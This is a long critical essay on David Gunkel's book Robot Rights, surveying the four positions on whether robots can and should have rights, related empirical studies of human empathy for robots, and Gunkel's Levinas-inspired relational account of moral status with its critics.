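# David Gunkel's Robot Rights and the relational approach to moral status

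## The book, its question and the concepts behind it

In *Robot Rights* (MIT Press, November 2018), David J. Gunkel, an American philosopher and media scholar at Northern Illinois University, examines whether robots can have rights and whether they should. The book covers both legal rights and moral status, which means counting morally for one's own sake. According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022), it was the first book devoted solely to the topic.

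The book has six chapters. In the first, Gunkel defines his terms and collects evidence that scholars had mostly refused to take the question seriously. He devotes each of the next four to one possible position: robots cannot and should not have rights, they can and should, they can but should not, or they cannot but should. He finds fault with all four. In the last chapter, he borrows an approach from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, in which moral status comes from how we respond to others, before we have settled what they are.

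The book does not give a verdict on whether robots can or should have rights. Gunkel promises "a serious philosophical case for the rights of robots" in the preface, but Ginszt (2019), in the review *The Status of Robots in Moral and Legal Systems*, reads him as endorsing none of the four positions. Two years after the book, in *2020*, an essay for his publisher's website, Gunkel (2020) wrote of the same question, "I honestly can't answer that question." In an interview on the Machine Ethics podcast, *47. Robot Rights with David Gunkel*, he called the book "a massive literature review", which is a fair description of most of it.

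### Earlier versions of the question

Gunkel trained in continental philosophy, with undergraduate work in environmental philosophy, and paid for graduate school by building websites. He told the Machine Ethics podcast that his interest in the subject came partly from the line people draw between "who" and "what", which animal and environmental ethics had already moved more than once. He said he also noticed that asking about machines split technologists and philosophers into hostile camps, and he wanted to know which assumptions caused the split.

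Gunkel first wrote about the moral standing of machines in a 2006 article, which became the last chapter of his book *Thinking Otherwise* (2007). Harris notes that the article cited almost no earlier work on the subject outside science fiction. The exception was "Ethics for Machines", a 2000 essay by J. Storrs Hall, who remarked that people had never thought they had moral duties to their machines, or that their machines had moral duties to them. Gunkel has continued to quote the remark ever since.

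*The Machine Question* (2012) was the first full-length treatment. Gunkel built it around the distinction between those who act morally and those who are owed something. He gave each a chapter, then explained in a third, again called "Thinking Otherwise", why he thought the distinction was inadequate. In his essay *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines* (2014), he argued that nobody can legitimately go on excluding machines from moral consideration. He offered no new test for including them, and ended by questioning the way philosophers decide moral standing.

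"The Other Question: Can and Should Robots Have Rights?", an article published online in 2017 and in print in 2018, outlines the plan of *Robot Rights*. In 2012 Gunkel had organised the material by agency and patiency. In the article he organised it by the two verbs in the subtitle, "can" and "should", which gave him the grid of four positions. In the book's acknowledgements he says that conversations in Vienna with the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh convinced him that the book had to be his next project.

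### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent is someone who can do right or wrong. A moral patient is someone to whom right or wrong can be done, or to whom others owe duties. Adult humans are both. In the Sentience Institute's *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), Gunkel gives a dog as an example of a patient that is not an agent. Nobody holds the dog responsible for barking at the postman, but we blame the postman if he kicks it. The "other question" in the article's title is whether machines can be moral patients. The familiar question is how to ensure that machines and the people who use them cause no harm.

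Gunkel argues that robot ethics had addressed agency and neglected patiency, partly because of how the field was defined. In 2004, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented the paper that he credits with founding machine ethics. It described the field as concerned with how machines behave towards human users and other machines, which left out how humans behave towards machines. Harris found a similar exclusion in the roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio's early programme for "roboethics", which covered the ethics of people who design and use robots.

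Colin Allen, whom Gunkel had criticised, objected in his review of *The Machine Question* that agency without patiency is common, since a surgeon can be good without ever having had an operation. The example is weaker than it looks, because such a surgeon could still have one. Allen made a better practical point, that although existing machines cannot suffer, they can do things that matter ethically, and engineers need to control that behaviour whatever anyone concludes about the machines' moral standing. This seems right and justifies studying agency on its own, but it leaves the question of moral standing unanswered.

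The neglect was also incomplete, because some researchers went beyond the boundaries that the founders of these fields had set. Harris points to Peter Asaro, who argued in 2006 that robot ethics should include how people treat robots, and to Steve Torrance, who asked a machine ethics symposium in 2005 whether the Universal Declaration of Human Rights might one day extend to humanoid robots.

### Why "robot" has no fixed definition

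In *Robot Rights*, Gunkel considers definitions of "robot" from dictionaries, the International Organization for Standardization and several philosophers, but settles on none of them. He told the Machine Ethics podcast that he was reviewing what other people had written, and they used "robot" and "AI" loosely and often interchangeably. A strict definition would have excluded some of the literature he wanted to examine.

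The history of the word "robot" is another difficulty. The word comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers rise against their makers, and Čapek took it from *robota*, a Czech word for work or forced labour. Robots were therefore characters in a story about servitude before anybody built one. Ginszt highlights Gunkel's observation that no other technology was portrayed in such detail before it reached the market, and that engineers therefore now work towards expectations that novels and films created.

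Having a body does not determine what counts as a robot either. Gunkel pointed out to the Sentience Institute that a cloud service also has a body, made of servers and cables, and he borrows the AI researcher Joanna Bryson's suggestion that a smartphone is a personal robot. This flexibility suits a survey, but it works less well in an argument about moral status, because a reason for protecting a companion robot that people have grown attached to may not apply to a phone.

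### What a right is

Gunkel defines "rights" more strictly, following Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who complained about a century ago that even lawyers used the word inconsistently, sometimes within one sentence. Hohfeld identified four elements, or "incidents", and each right consists of one or more of them.

- A **privilege** is a freedom to do something, in that the holder has no duty to refrain. By 2022, Gunkel told the Sentience Institute, twelve American states had given delivery robots the rights of pedestrians. Being free to use the crosswalk is a privilege.
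- A **claim** puts a duty on somebody else. Inframethodology's *The Virginia Incident*, a critical blog post on Gunkel's use of Hohfeld, stresses this pairing: if one party has a right to something, another has a duty not to prevent it. The French lawyers Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan proposed a right to privacy for household robots, and as a claim it would oblige outsiders to leave the robot's data alone.
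- A **power** is the ability to change what others may or must do. The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), imagines a robot with a right to bodily integrity, whose consent would release other people from their duty not to interfere with its body.
- An **immunity** protects the holder against other people's powers. Gunkel mentions immunity from disclosure for a device such as Amazon's Alexa. Nobody would then have the power to make it give up what it had recorded.

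In Ginszt's summary, privileges and claims are first-order incidents, while powers and immunities are second-order incidents, which govern how the first-order ones can change. Gunkel uses the scheme mainly to separate robot rights from human rights. Opponents tend to take "robot rights" as a proposal to give robots the whole set of human rights, but one could grant a household device a single claim to privacy without, as Gunkel puts it, having to "give it the vote".

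Hohfeld's analysis describes what a right consists of but leaves open who can hold one. Two standard theories address that question. According to the will theory, a right-holder must be able to exercise the right, for instance by asserting a claim on its own behalf. A robot would need something like a will, and a machine that merely produced the words of a claim would not obviously qualify. According to the interest theory, a right-holder only needs interests important enough to put others under a duty, whether or not it can speak up for them. A robot would not need the power of choice, but things would have to be able to go well or badly for it.

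Gunkel thinks the dispute between the two theories cannot be resolved and declines to choose. He wants readers to notice how much depends on the choice, since a petition for habeas corpus on behalf of an elephant looks quite different under each. His neutrality leaves him open to an objection, because he conceded to the Sentience Institute that "Our current technologies don't have interests", and on the interest theory this means present-day robots hold no rights of their own. The Bensoussans' proposal fits this, since the privacy it protects is the family's. Gunkel replies that rights are also a tool for sorting out competing claims, as the crosswalk laws show, and that corporations have them too. This is a good defence of legal rights for robots, but it does little to show that anyone can wrong a robot.

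### "Can" and "should"

The two verbs in Gunkel's question come from a passage in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume noticed that writers on morality would reason about what is the case and then, without warning, start drawing conclusions about what ought to be. He said this step needs a reason, because a statement of fact does not by itself establish what anyone should do.

Gunkel maps "can" onto "is" and "should" onto "ought". *The Other Question* (Gunkel, 2019), a set of lecture slides named after the article, restates "Can robots have rights?" as whether robots are capable of being moral subjects. He calls this an ontological question, one about what exists and what it is like. The slides restate "Should robots have rights?" as whether we ought to consider robots moral subjects, which he calls an axiological question, one of value. He labels the affirmative answers S1 (robots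 can have rights) and S2 (robots should have rights) and marks a denial with an exclamation mark, so !S1 means that robots cannot have rights. Affirming or denying each statement gives the four positions. In the double no and the double yes, he places an arrow between the statements because people who hold those views usually infer the second from the first, which is the step from "is" to "ought" that Hume warned about.

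Danaher, writing on Philosophical Disquisitions, doubted that the mapping is so clean. He argued that before anyone can say whether robots are capable of having rights, they need a justification of rights that identifies the relevant capacities, and that this justification is itself moral. "Can robots have rights?" therefore contains both a factual question, such as whether a robot feels pain, and a moral one, such as whether feeling pain entitles a being to protection. The objection looks sound. It doesn't undermine the four positions as a classification, but it means that "can" is not purely a question of "is".

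Gunkel has also used "can" in a second sense. When the Sentience Institute asked him about it in 2022, he said that of course robots can have rights, since all it takes is a law granting them. In that sense !S1 is false, which rules out the two positions that include it. The book's scheme of four positions only works if "can" refers to what robots are capable of.

### The "unthinkable" question

The first chapter is titled "Thinking the Unthinkable", after the AI writer David Levy's 2005 remark that many people find the notion of robots having rights unthinkable. Gunkel distinguishes two meanings of the word. An idea may be unthinkable because it does not fit the available concepts. If every technology is by definition a means to human ends, for example, a robot with rights makes no sense. An idea may also be unthinkable in the sense that people decide not to think about it because they consider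 it a waste of time.

Gunkel illustrates the second meaning with many quotations. The roboticist Noel Sharkey called machine consciousness and rights "fairy tale stuff", and his colleague Alan Winfield knew of nobody in serious robotics who would use the phrase "robot rights". The philosopher Luciano Floridi found such speculation "distracting and irresponsible". Besides this ridicule, Gunkel points to the exclusions by definition already described and to a third group of works that mention robot rights only in a footnote or an aside, which he calls literal marginalisation.

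The quotations support Gunkel's point less than he wants. Sharkey complained that talk of rights drew attention away from public safety when millions of domestic robots were on the way. That is a claim about priorities, and someone can make it after thinking the idea of robot rights through. Floridi's dismissal is odder, because his own "information ethics" grants at least a little moral value to every informational object. Harris reports that he made the remark in a newspaper article about legal personhood, where he worried that giving robots a legal personality would let the people who control them escape responsibility.

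Scholars had also written a good deal about robot rights. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote about the "civil rights of robots" in 1964, and legal scholars took up the subject in the 1980s. Harris judges that from the mid-2010s on, it was no longer reasonable to say that scholars had not addressed it. Gunkel documents the attitude of a particular group, mostly roboticists and AI ethicists, and his description of them is largely accurate.

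Two events had meanwhile brought the question into the news. In 2016 the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs raised the question of which legal category robots belong in, in a draft report described in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Citizen Sophia and Legal Status* (2017). In 2017 the full Parliament passed a resolution recommending that some robots be given the legal status of "electronic persons". More than 250 scientists, engineers and other AI professionals signed an open letter against the idea.

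Then, on 25 October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment summit in Riyadh that it had made Sophia, a talking humanoid from Hanson Robotics, a citizen. The government gave no details of what this citizenship involved. Many commentators took it for a publicity stunt, and in *What Exactly Does It Mean to Give a Robot Citizenship?*, Weaver (2017) quotes Bryson as saying, "It's obviously bullshit." Gunkel's project was already eleven years old, but both events gave academics a reason to write. Harris searched 270 publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities and found "European Parliament" and "Sophia" in 30 each.

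Of the two, the European proposal matters more to Gunkel's argument. *The Other Question From Responsibility to Rights* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2019), the announcement of a 2019 lecture by Gunkel, opens with the proposal and then turns to the question of when, if ever, an artefact would have to count as more than an instrument. In his 2020 essay, Gunkel focuses less on which side was right than on the assumption shared by the Parliament and the signatories of the letter that everything is either a person or property. He traces this division to the Roman jurist Gaius. The two sides argued only about which category robots belonged in.

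## Four answers to whether robots can and should have rights

All four combinations of answers to Gunkel's two questions have defenders. Deborah Johnson, an American computer ethicist, holds that computers are products of human activity and always will be. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, think that a machine with the right mental capacities would deserve moral consideration. Joanna Bryson argues that we should neither build such machines nor give them rights, even if we could. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, has argued that the law should protect some robots even though they feel nothing.

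An arrow in the table marks the two positions whose defenders infer "should" from "can". On Gunkel's reading, Bryson and Darling reject that inference.

| Position | Main defenders | Gunkel's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot, so should not (!S1 → !S2) | Deborah Johnson | A machine is more than a tool; people do not treat social robots as tools; the view is culturally narrow |
| Can, so should (S1 → S2) | Ben Goertzel, Robert Sparrow | It postpones the decision; nobody agrees on what consciousness is or how to detect it; proving that a robot can suffer means making one suffer |
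| Can, but should not (S1, !S2) | Joanna Bryson | It forbids responses that people cannot help having; a class of slaves harms its masters |
| Cannot, but should (!S1, S2) | Kate Darling | Feelings vary; how a robot appears is still an "is"; the protection is for our sake |

### Robots as instruments

Gunkel takes his description of the instrumental theory from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who wrote in 1954 that everyone knows technology is a means to an end and a human activity. If technology can be nothing more, then a robot, however complicated, is also just a means, and nobody can owe it anything. On this view, someone who smashes a neighbour's robot wrongs only the neighbour. Johnson applied the idea to future computer systems in 2006, writing that they will still be the products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions, however independently they come to behave.

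Gunkel's first objection is that machines are not tools. Philosophical Disquisitions explains that he draws on a distinction in Hegel and Marx between a tool, which assists a worker, and a machine, which can replace one. A robot that works unsupervised and learns from its mistakes is more like the worker than the tool. This objection corrects the instrumentalists' terminology but does little to refute their theory, since power looms replaced weavers and were still means to the mill owners' ends.

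His second objection concerns how people behave. Soldiers grow attached to bomb-disposal robots such as the PackBot, which nobody designed to be lovable. Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, describes troops who gave their robots names, promotions and "purple hearts" and were very upset when they "died". She also retells a *Washington Post* story about a six-legged robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. The colonel in charge called the test inhumane and stopped it because he could not bear to watch the burned machine drag itself along on its last leg.

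Gunkel also relies on Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who argued in the 1990s that people apply the rules of social life even to ordinary computers. But in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) reports a direct replication of the original experiment in which participants no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. She suggests that the effect may only occur with new kinds of technology. Robots are newer, but in *One size fits all*, a study from January 2026, participants did not show robots the same consideration that people show each other, even after the researchers had adapted the task to robots.

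The stories about soldiers don't depend on Reeves and Nass, but an instrumentalist can accept all of them. Sailors love their ships too, and ships are still instruments. Attachment shows that people don't always *treat* robots as instruments, but it doesn't settle whether robots are instruments.

The third objection is that the instrumental theory presents one culture's view as universal. Ignas Kalpokas, reviewing the book for the LSE, quotes Gunkel's warning that denying robots rights because of their different nature "risks a kind of cultural and intellectual imperialism". The usual contrast is with Japan. The MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* attributes Western wariness to differences in religion and in the history of slavery. The writer recalls a professor arguing in the late 1980s that Shinto had helped the Japanese to integrate robots into society,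 though he has forgotten the professor's name. This is weak evidence about a whole country, and disagreement between cultures would not show who is right. But the disagreement does mean that instrumentalists need to argue for something they tend to treat as obvious.

### Robots that qualify for rights

The properties approach bases an entity's moral status on what it is or can do. Proposed properties include sentience, consciousness, reason and autonomy. The approach is modelled on the case for animals' moral status. Jeremy Bentham asked whether animals can suffer, and later philosophers such as Peter Singer extended moral concern to every creature that can. Goertzel wrote in 2002 that AI programs were then too primitive for their morality to be a serious issue, but that this would change once machines equalled or surpassed human intelligence.

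In 2004, Sparrow proposed a test for whether a machine has the moral standing of a person. He imagined a hospital in a power failure, where somebody must choose between saving a patient on life support and saving an artificial intelligence. The machine passes if the choice is as hard as one between two human beings.

Gunkel complains that this approach defers the question indefinitely, since the robot that would qualify is always in the future. In his lecture slides, he calls it "a decision not to decide". This is unfair, because a conditional answer does tell people what to look for. His stronger complaint is that people would not know when they had found it. Philosophers do not agree on what consciousness is, and nobody can observe it directly in anyone else. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. Gunkel pointed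 out to the Sentience Institute that Lemoine had to judge by how LaMDA behaved in conversation.

Danaher, who favours the properties approach, replies on Philosophical Disquisitions that these problems are not special to robots. We can't be certain that other people are conscious either, yet we give them rights. He is right that the doubt is the same in kind, but it's much larger for robots. Other people have bodies and brains like ours and share our evolutionary history, whereas an engineer can build a machine to produce the signs of pain and nothing else. Ginszt quotes Gunkel's version of the puzzle, whether "a simulated pain [is] painful".

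Gunkel's last objection is moral. Proving that a robot can suffer means building one that does, and by then somebody has already wronged it. This is a good reason for caution but an odd objection to the properties approach, because it only works if a robot's suffering would matter morally, which Goertzel's side already holds.

### Bryson's case against robots with rights

Bryson chose her most notorious title, *Robots Should Be Slaves*, to get her argument noticed. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, and colleagues kept telling her that it would be unethical to unplug it. Hardly anyone noticed her paper about this, "Just an Artifact", and a second attempt under another title did no better. She told Imaginary Worlds' *The Robot Uprising* that she saw the next invitation as her chance to get the message across. In the resulting paper (Bryson, 2010),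 she explains that by slaves she means "servants you own". She later replaced the word "slaves" with "servants".

In the chapter, she is concerned with people. Time and attention are limited, and she thinks people already spend too much of both on substitutes for company, such as television and computer games. A robot is a tempting substitute because it is undemanding. Its owner can delete its memory of an embarrassing moment, or switch it off and go to bed. She allows that an emotional bond with a robot might benefit someone who is isolated, as a dog does, but she worries about everyone else.

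Bryson also worries that if a robot can take the blame, the organisation that built or deployed it can escape it. She compares this to blaming the abuse at Abu Ghraib on a few "bad apples" among the privates when the chain of command had created the conditions for it. Her everyday example is an unstaffed railway station, where nobody is there to apologise or find you a taxi to the airport when the early Sunday train fails to stop.

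Most of the duties she proposes therefore fall on manufacturers. They should back up a robot's memory off-site, mass-produce its body, avoid a human shape where they can, and give it no capacity to suffer. Nobody should have to hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. In effect, she wants manufacturers to make sure that no robot passes Sparrow's test.

Bryson's later statements are more explicit about robots that might qualify for rights. In a March 2016 update to her blog post *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), she agrees that nobody should own a moral subject. But she says that, as a matter of economic and political reality, we will own whatever we manufacture, so we should not manufacture moral subjects. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she adds that societies construct their ethical systems as well as their machines, so moral status is not something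 we discover. She doubts that a coherent ethics would include machines as moral subjects, and concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

The step about ownership is the weak one because, as Danaher observes, property rights are not part of the natural order. The law could declare that nobody owns a robot of a certain kind, just as it does not let a fertility clinic own the children it helps to create. Her argument about responsibility is stronger because it does not depend on this step.

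Gunkel accuses Bryson of asceticism for asking people to suppress involuntary responses. This is partly a misreading. She says in the chapter that the task is "not to stop people from naming or petting their robots", and she wants most people to understand that robots are machines and to spend time and money on them accordingly. But he has a point about her remedies. Soldiers mourn PackBots even though they are not humanoid. Knowing that a robot is a machine doesn't end the attachment either. Darling reports that owners of Sony's AIBO robot dog, who knew what it was, took it out of the room while they changed clothes.

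Gunkel also objects to what he calls "Slavery 2.0", because keeping a class of slaves, even artificial ones, could corrupt the people who give the orders. Danaher finds this less persuasive, since the effect would depend on what the servants are like. A household of obsequious humanoids like C-3PO might be bad for its owners' characters, but a dishwasher probably wouldn't be. Bryson prefers robots that do not look human, which already answers much of the objection, though she invited it by using the word "slaves".

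### Darling's case for legal protection

Darling observes that people do not treat a social robot as they treat a toaster. It mimics the cues by which we recognise feelings, and we respond even when we know it has none. She argues that animal protection law has followed similar sentiments. Many Americans oppose slaughtering horses for meat, although no biological difference between horses and cows justifies the distinction, and few people cared about saving whales until they heard recordings of whale song. If enough people come to feel the same way about robots, they may ask for laws against mistreating them. In the abstract of her full paper, Darling refers to "limited legal protections" analogous to animal abuse laws.

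Darling adds Immanuel Kant's argument that people who are cruel to animals become cruel to one another. Parents stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet partly because it was expensive and partly because the child might kick the cat next. But she cautions that lawmakers would have to define "social robot" and "mistreatment", and that restricting what owners may do with their property could discourage investment in robotics.

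Gunkel supports the psychological part of this case with laboratory research. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012) showed every participant two kinds of video, one in which a person treated Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, kindly and one in which a person tortured it. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* reports that there were forty volunteers and that the robot purred and babbled when petted but cried and choked when abused. Some participants had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, and the others had never seen one.

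The torture video raised participants' physiological arousal. After watching it, they also reported more negative and fewer positive feelings, and expressed concern for the robot. The ten minutes of play made no difference, which suggests that people were reacting to the display of distress rather than to any relationship with Pleo, although ten minutes is little time to form one.

Studies that compare robots with humans have more mixed results. In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) recorded the brain activity of 15 students as they looked at 56 photographs of human and robot hands, some being cut with a knife. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared, painful scenes produced a larger response than painless ones for both kinds of hand. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds, the effect of pain was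 significant only for human hands, but the difference between human and robot hands was not significant (p = 0.079). The robot hand had the same basic shape as a human one, which may have strengthened the response to it.

Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, showed 39 students human and robot faces, with or without a needle piercing them. The students rated the human faces as feeling more pain, but their prefrontal cortex activity did not differ significantly between human and robot faces. It also did not differ significantly between faces with and without a needle, so the result is poor evidence that people empathise equally with humans and robots. The most relevant finding for Darling may be about people's moral judgements rather than their feelings. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing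 a robot*, had people rate 16 video clips of abuse and found no significant difference in how moral they judged abuse of robots and abuse of humans to be.

These experiments show that people react to the abuse of robots. They did not test the Kantian claim that abusing robots makes people treat each other worse, which Darling needs to persuade anyone who does not share that reaction.

Gunkel points out that many people do not share the feelings about robots that Darling appeals to. Darling's own evidence supports him, since viewers of online videos of Pleo "torture" were split between amusement and outrage. Zuckerman (2013), in *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, reports that a woman told Darling she would have no problem torturing a robot and asked whether that made her a bad person, and Darling said yes. So Darling does not let each person's feelings settle the matter, but she then needs to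 explain why the woman's reaction is wrong. The variation matters less for legislation, because a law against cruelty to animals does not require everyone to like animals.

Gunkel next objects that Darling has only exchanged one "is" for another. She derives duties from how robots appear to us instead of from what they are, but how they appear is also a fact. This objection would be serious if she moved straight from the psychology to a duty. But in her abstract, reproduced by barnoldlaw (2012) in *Silicon Rights*, she presents the analysis as descriptive and as a basis for normative discussion, and the Kantian argument supplies a moral premise.

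Finally, Gunkel objects, quoting the roboticist Sabine Hauert, that the arrangement protects robots "for the sake of the humans, not for the sake of the robots". This is true, and Darling could accept it. A parliament may protect a robot for the sake of the people who care about it, but such a law would not make the robot a moral patient. Gunkel wants an account in which the robot itself could matter morally, so he must distinguish his proposal from Darling's.

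### One robot under all four positions

Paro is a robotic baby seal that nursing homes use for therapy. It responds to touch and learns individual voices, and Darling reports that most patients treat it as if it were alive. Suppose a care worker loses patience with its noises and kicks it in front of a resident who is fond of it.

For Johnson, the worker has damaged the nursing home's property and upset the resident. If the home forgives the damage, only the resident has a complaint. Goertzel and Sparrow would agree with Johnson for now because Paro can't feel the kick, but they would ask whether a later model could. Bryson would also agree about the kick, and would want the manufacturer to have stored Paro's memory so that the home could replace the body. The resident could go on petting it, as long as the people around her remembered that it was a machine. The kick itself might be an offence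 only under the kind of law Darling describes, which could apply even if the home did not mind and the resident had been out of the room.

So three of the four positions lead to the same conclusion about the current Paro. They would differ on a future Paro that could suffer. Goertzel and Sparrow would give it moral consideration. Bryson would say that nobody should have built it, though she has already agreed that nobody should own it if it were built.

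### Problems with the grid

That agreement makes Bryson an awkward example of "can, but should not". In the blog post, she accepts that no one should own a robot with the properties of a moral subject, and she opposes making one for that reason. Her position is close to the properties approach, with an added ban on making such robots.

Bryson fits her category better if "can" has its legal sense, in which passing a law is enough. Kalpokas reads this part of the book that way in an LSE review, and Gunkel's slides quote Bryson saying in 2016 that it is "unquestionably within our society's capacity" to define robots as moral agents and patients. But Johnson could say the same, since a parliament could pass such a law, however foolish, even if the instrumental theory is true. For Goertzel and Sparrow, "can" refers to the robot's own capacities. Darling's position requires both meanings. Robots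 cannot have rights because they lack the relevant capacities, but the law must be able to grant them rights, or there would be no point in asking lawmakers to act.

The grid also treats "rights" as a single thing to grant or refuse, although Gunkel's first chapter distinguishes privileges, claims, powers and immunities. Darling discusses something like a claim not to suffer abuse. Bryson opposes legal personality and any arrangement that lets a robot take the blame for its actions. A legislature could follow both by making it an offence to torture a Pleo while holding the manufacturer liable for everything the robot does.

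Danaher would replace both questions. He argues on Philosophical Disquisitions that the interesting ones are whether anyone could build a robot that meets the conditions for having rights, and whether anyone should. Gunkel discusses the ethics of building such robots as a difficulty for the properties approach rather than as one of the book's two organising questions. Whether to build them deserves more prominence, because a manufacturer has to answer that question before there is any robot whose rights a court could consider.

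## Thinking otherwise: moral status from relations

Gunkel calls the approach that he borrows from Levinas "thinking otherwise". The argument for it has four steps:

1. We have to respond to others before we know what they are, so ethics comes before ontology.
2. The encounter therefore settles an entity's moral status.
3. Nobody can say in advance what we might encounter in this way, so nobody can rule out robots.
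4. We should therefore ask what it takes for something to confront us as an Other, instead of asking who has rights.

### The Other and the face

Levinas called whoever confronts me "the Other", and the way they confront me "the face". He did not mean eyes and a mouth, and even a person's back can be a face in his sense. In *Alterity and Transcendence*, a collection of texts from 1967 to 1989, Levinas (1999) illustrates this with a scene from Vasily Grossman's novel *Life and Fate*. Relatives of political prisoners are queuing at the Lubianka in Moscow for news, and can see only each other's backs. A woman in the queue notices that the raised shoulders seem to shout and sob.

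A face in this sense is a person's exposure to death. The Other could die, and I could kill them or leave them to die alone. Levinas takes the face to mean "Thou shalt not kill", and he thinks it makes me responsible before I have done or agreed to anything. In the essay *The Rights of Man and the Rights of the Other*, he plays on the French verb *regarder*, which means both to look at and to concern. The Other looks at me and also concerns me, as someone I am answerable for.

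None of this tells anyone what to do in a particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas* quotes Jacques Derrida's remark that "Levinas does not want to propose laws or moral rules". Levinas was trying to explain how anyone comes to care about acting well, so his work is an awkward basis for a policy on robots.

### Responding before knowing

*A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh 2025) is the most recent full statement of the approach. They think the properties approach has the order backwards, because we first treat someone as if they matter and afterwards "find" in them the property that justifies it. They call this "deriving the is from a prior ought".

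History gives the relational view some support. Men who denied women an education also denied that women could reason, and the denial was convenient. But we now say that those men were mistaken, because women could reason all along. If women's ability to reason had only been a product of how men treated them, the men would have been right.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, grants that Gunkel is probably right that people respond to others before considering their mental properties, but he denies that this makes those properties unimportant to how we ought to treat someone. Suppose a driver swerves to avoid a dog and then sees that it was a plastic bag. She was right to swerve, but she owes the bag nothing because of what it is, which she learned only after she responded.

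Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to reject properties, only to treat them as results of our dealings with others. They add, following Kant, that we have access only to how things appear to us, not to things in themselves. This answers critics who think the approach has no place for properties, but not Nyholm, whose point was about what justifies a response rather than whether properties or relations come first.

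### Settling status in the encounter

The 2025 chapter describes moral status as "a socially constructed recognition" that emerges from relationships. For Levinas, by contrast, the face of the other commands me, and I am responsible even if I walk past. If people construct moral status by recognising it, then nobody has failed in a duty when it goes unrecognised. Gunkel draws on both ideas, and most of the objections are more damaging to the idea that moral status is socially constructed.

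The most common objection is relativism. The philosopher Vincent Müller complained that if status depends on relationships, "anything goes". In the book, Gunkel answers that he can reject absolute standards without rejecting all standards, and he adopts a form of ethical pluralism. The 2025 chapter develops this reply using Charles Ess's account of pluralism as shared norms that different cultures interpret differently. Coeckelbergh adds that moral status, once a community has established it, is a social fact that an individual cannot change by wishing, just as she cannot change the value of a banknote.

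In *Thinking unwise*, Barrow (2022) finds the appeal to pluralism unconvincing. Pluralists normally accept several basic moral values, whereas Gunkel objects to fixing any criterion in advance. Without a principle for ranking people's responses, Gunkel can't say that one response is better than another, but such a principle would be the kind of criterion he objects to. This seems right, although Barrow goes too far in calling the result "extreme" relativism, because social facts do constrain individuals.

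Relying on social facts is a problem because a whole community can be wrong. Slavery, for example, was a social fact. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want their approach to help people criticise such exclusions, but they don't explain what standard a critic could appeal to when a whole society accepts the exclusion.

A different objection is that the approach puts human beings back at the centre. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, distinguishes two kinds of anthropocentrism. In the ethical kind, only humans matter, or they matter far more than anything else. In the axiological kind, other things matter too, but only because humans value them. Sætra thinks Gunkel's approach avoids the ethical kind but is still anthropocentric in the axiological sense. Gunkel had criticised Darling's proposal that "what ultimately matters is how 'we' see things",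 and Sætra makes the same criticism of Gunkel.

Barrow makes a similar point with another of Gunkel's phrases, arguing that humans remain "both judge and jury". This version is weaker than Sætra's, since humans do the judging under any moral theory that humans apply. Sætra's concerns the judgement's role in creating moral status. If my response to a pig creates its status, I can't be wrong about that status, whereas on the properties approach the pig can suffer even if I think it doesn't. Gunkel could avoid this problem by returning to Levinas, for whom the demand comes from the Other. But Sætra objects that the relationships in this literature are one-sided, because what happens in the robot makes no difference to them. He doesn't think anthropocentrism is always bad, and suggests that relationalists admit to a weak form of it.

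Sætra also argues that relationalism is the properties approach in disguise, because how we relate to something depends on what it is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh claim the reverse, calling the properties approach "a camouflaged variety of relationalism". Their claim is least convincing for robots, because before any customer meets a social robot, engineers have already chosen its eyes and voice to produce a response.

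Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, would go further than Gunkel and Coeckelbergh. She calls theirs an "as-if properties approach" because people treat a robot as if it had mental capacities, and those capacities are still drawn from human beings. She would start from what humans and non-humans do together. For example, a surgeon working with the da Vinci robot performs a "hybrid action" that neither could perform alone. This may well change how we think about responsibility for the operation, but it doesn't show that anyone could wrong the robot.

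Puzio also objects that an entity may appear differently to different people, while human dignity is supposed to protect everyone however they appear. This is a good objection, but it is hard to reconcile with her wish for a more relational ethics, because people have this kind of dignity whatever their relationships.

### Darling, Coeckelbergh and Danaher

Gunkel's view is easy to confuse with three others, including Darling's. Darling would protect robots because people see feelings in them and because cruelty to robots may spread to how people treat each other and animals. Gunkel insists that the Other matters as something different from us, not as a reflection of us, so in principle a robot would not need to resemble a person or a pet to matter morally.

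Coeckelbergh's 2010 social-relational account is closer to Gunkel's. Sætra quotes its central idea, which is to replace certainty about what an entity is with "the features of the entity as they appear to us" in a particular relationship and its social setting. Features, as they appear to us, therefore still serve as criteria for moral status, whereas Gunkel, following Levinas, thinks the Other makes a demand on me before I have picked out any features. In later work, Coeckelbergh has paid more attention to language, arguing that declarations about moral status help create it. He has also put less emphasis than Gunkel on the standing of machines.

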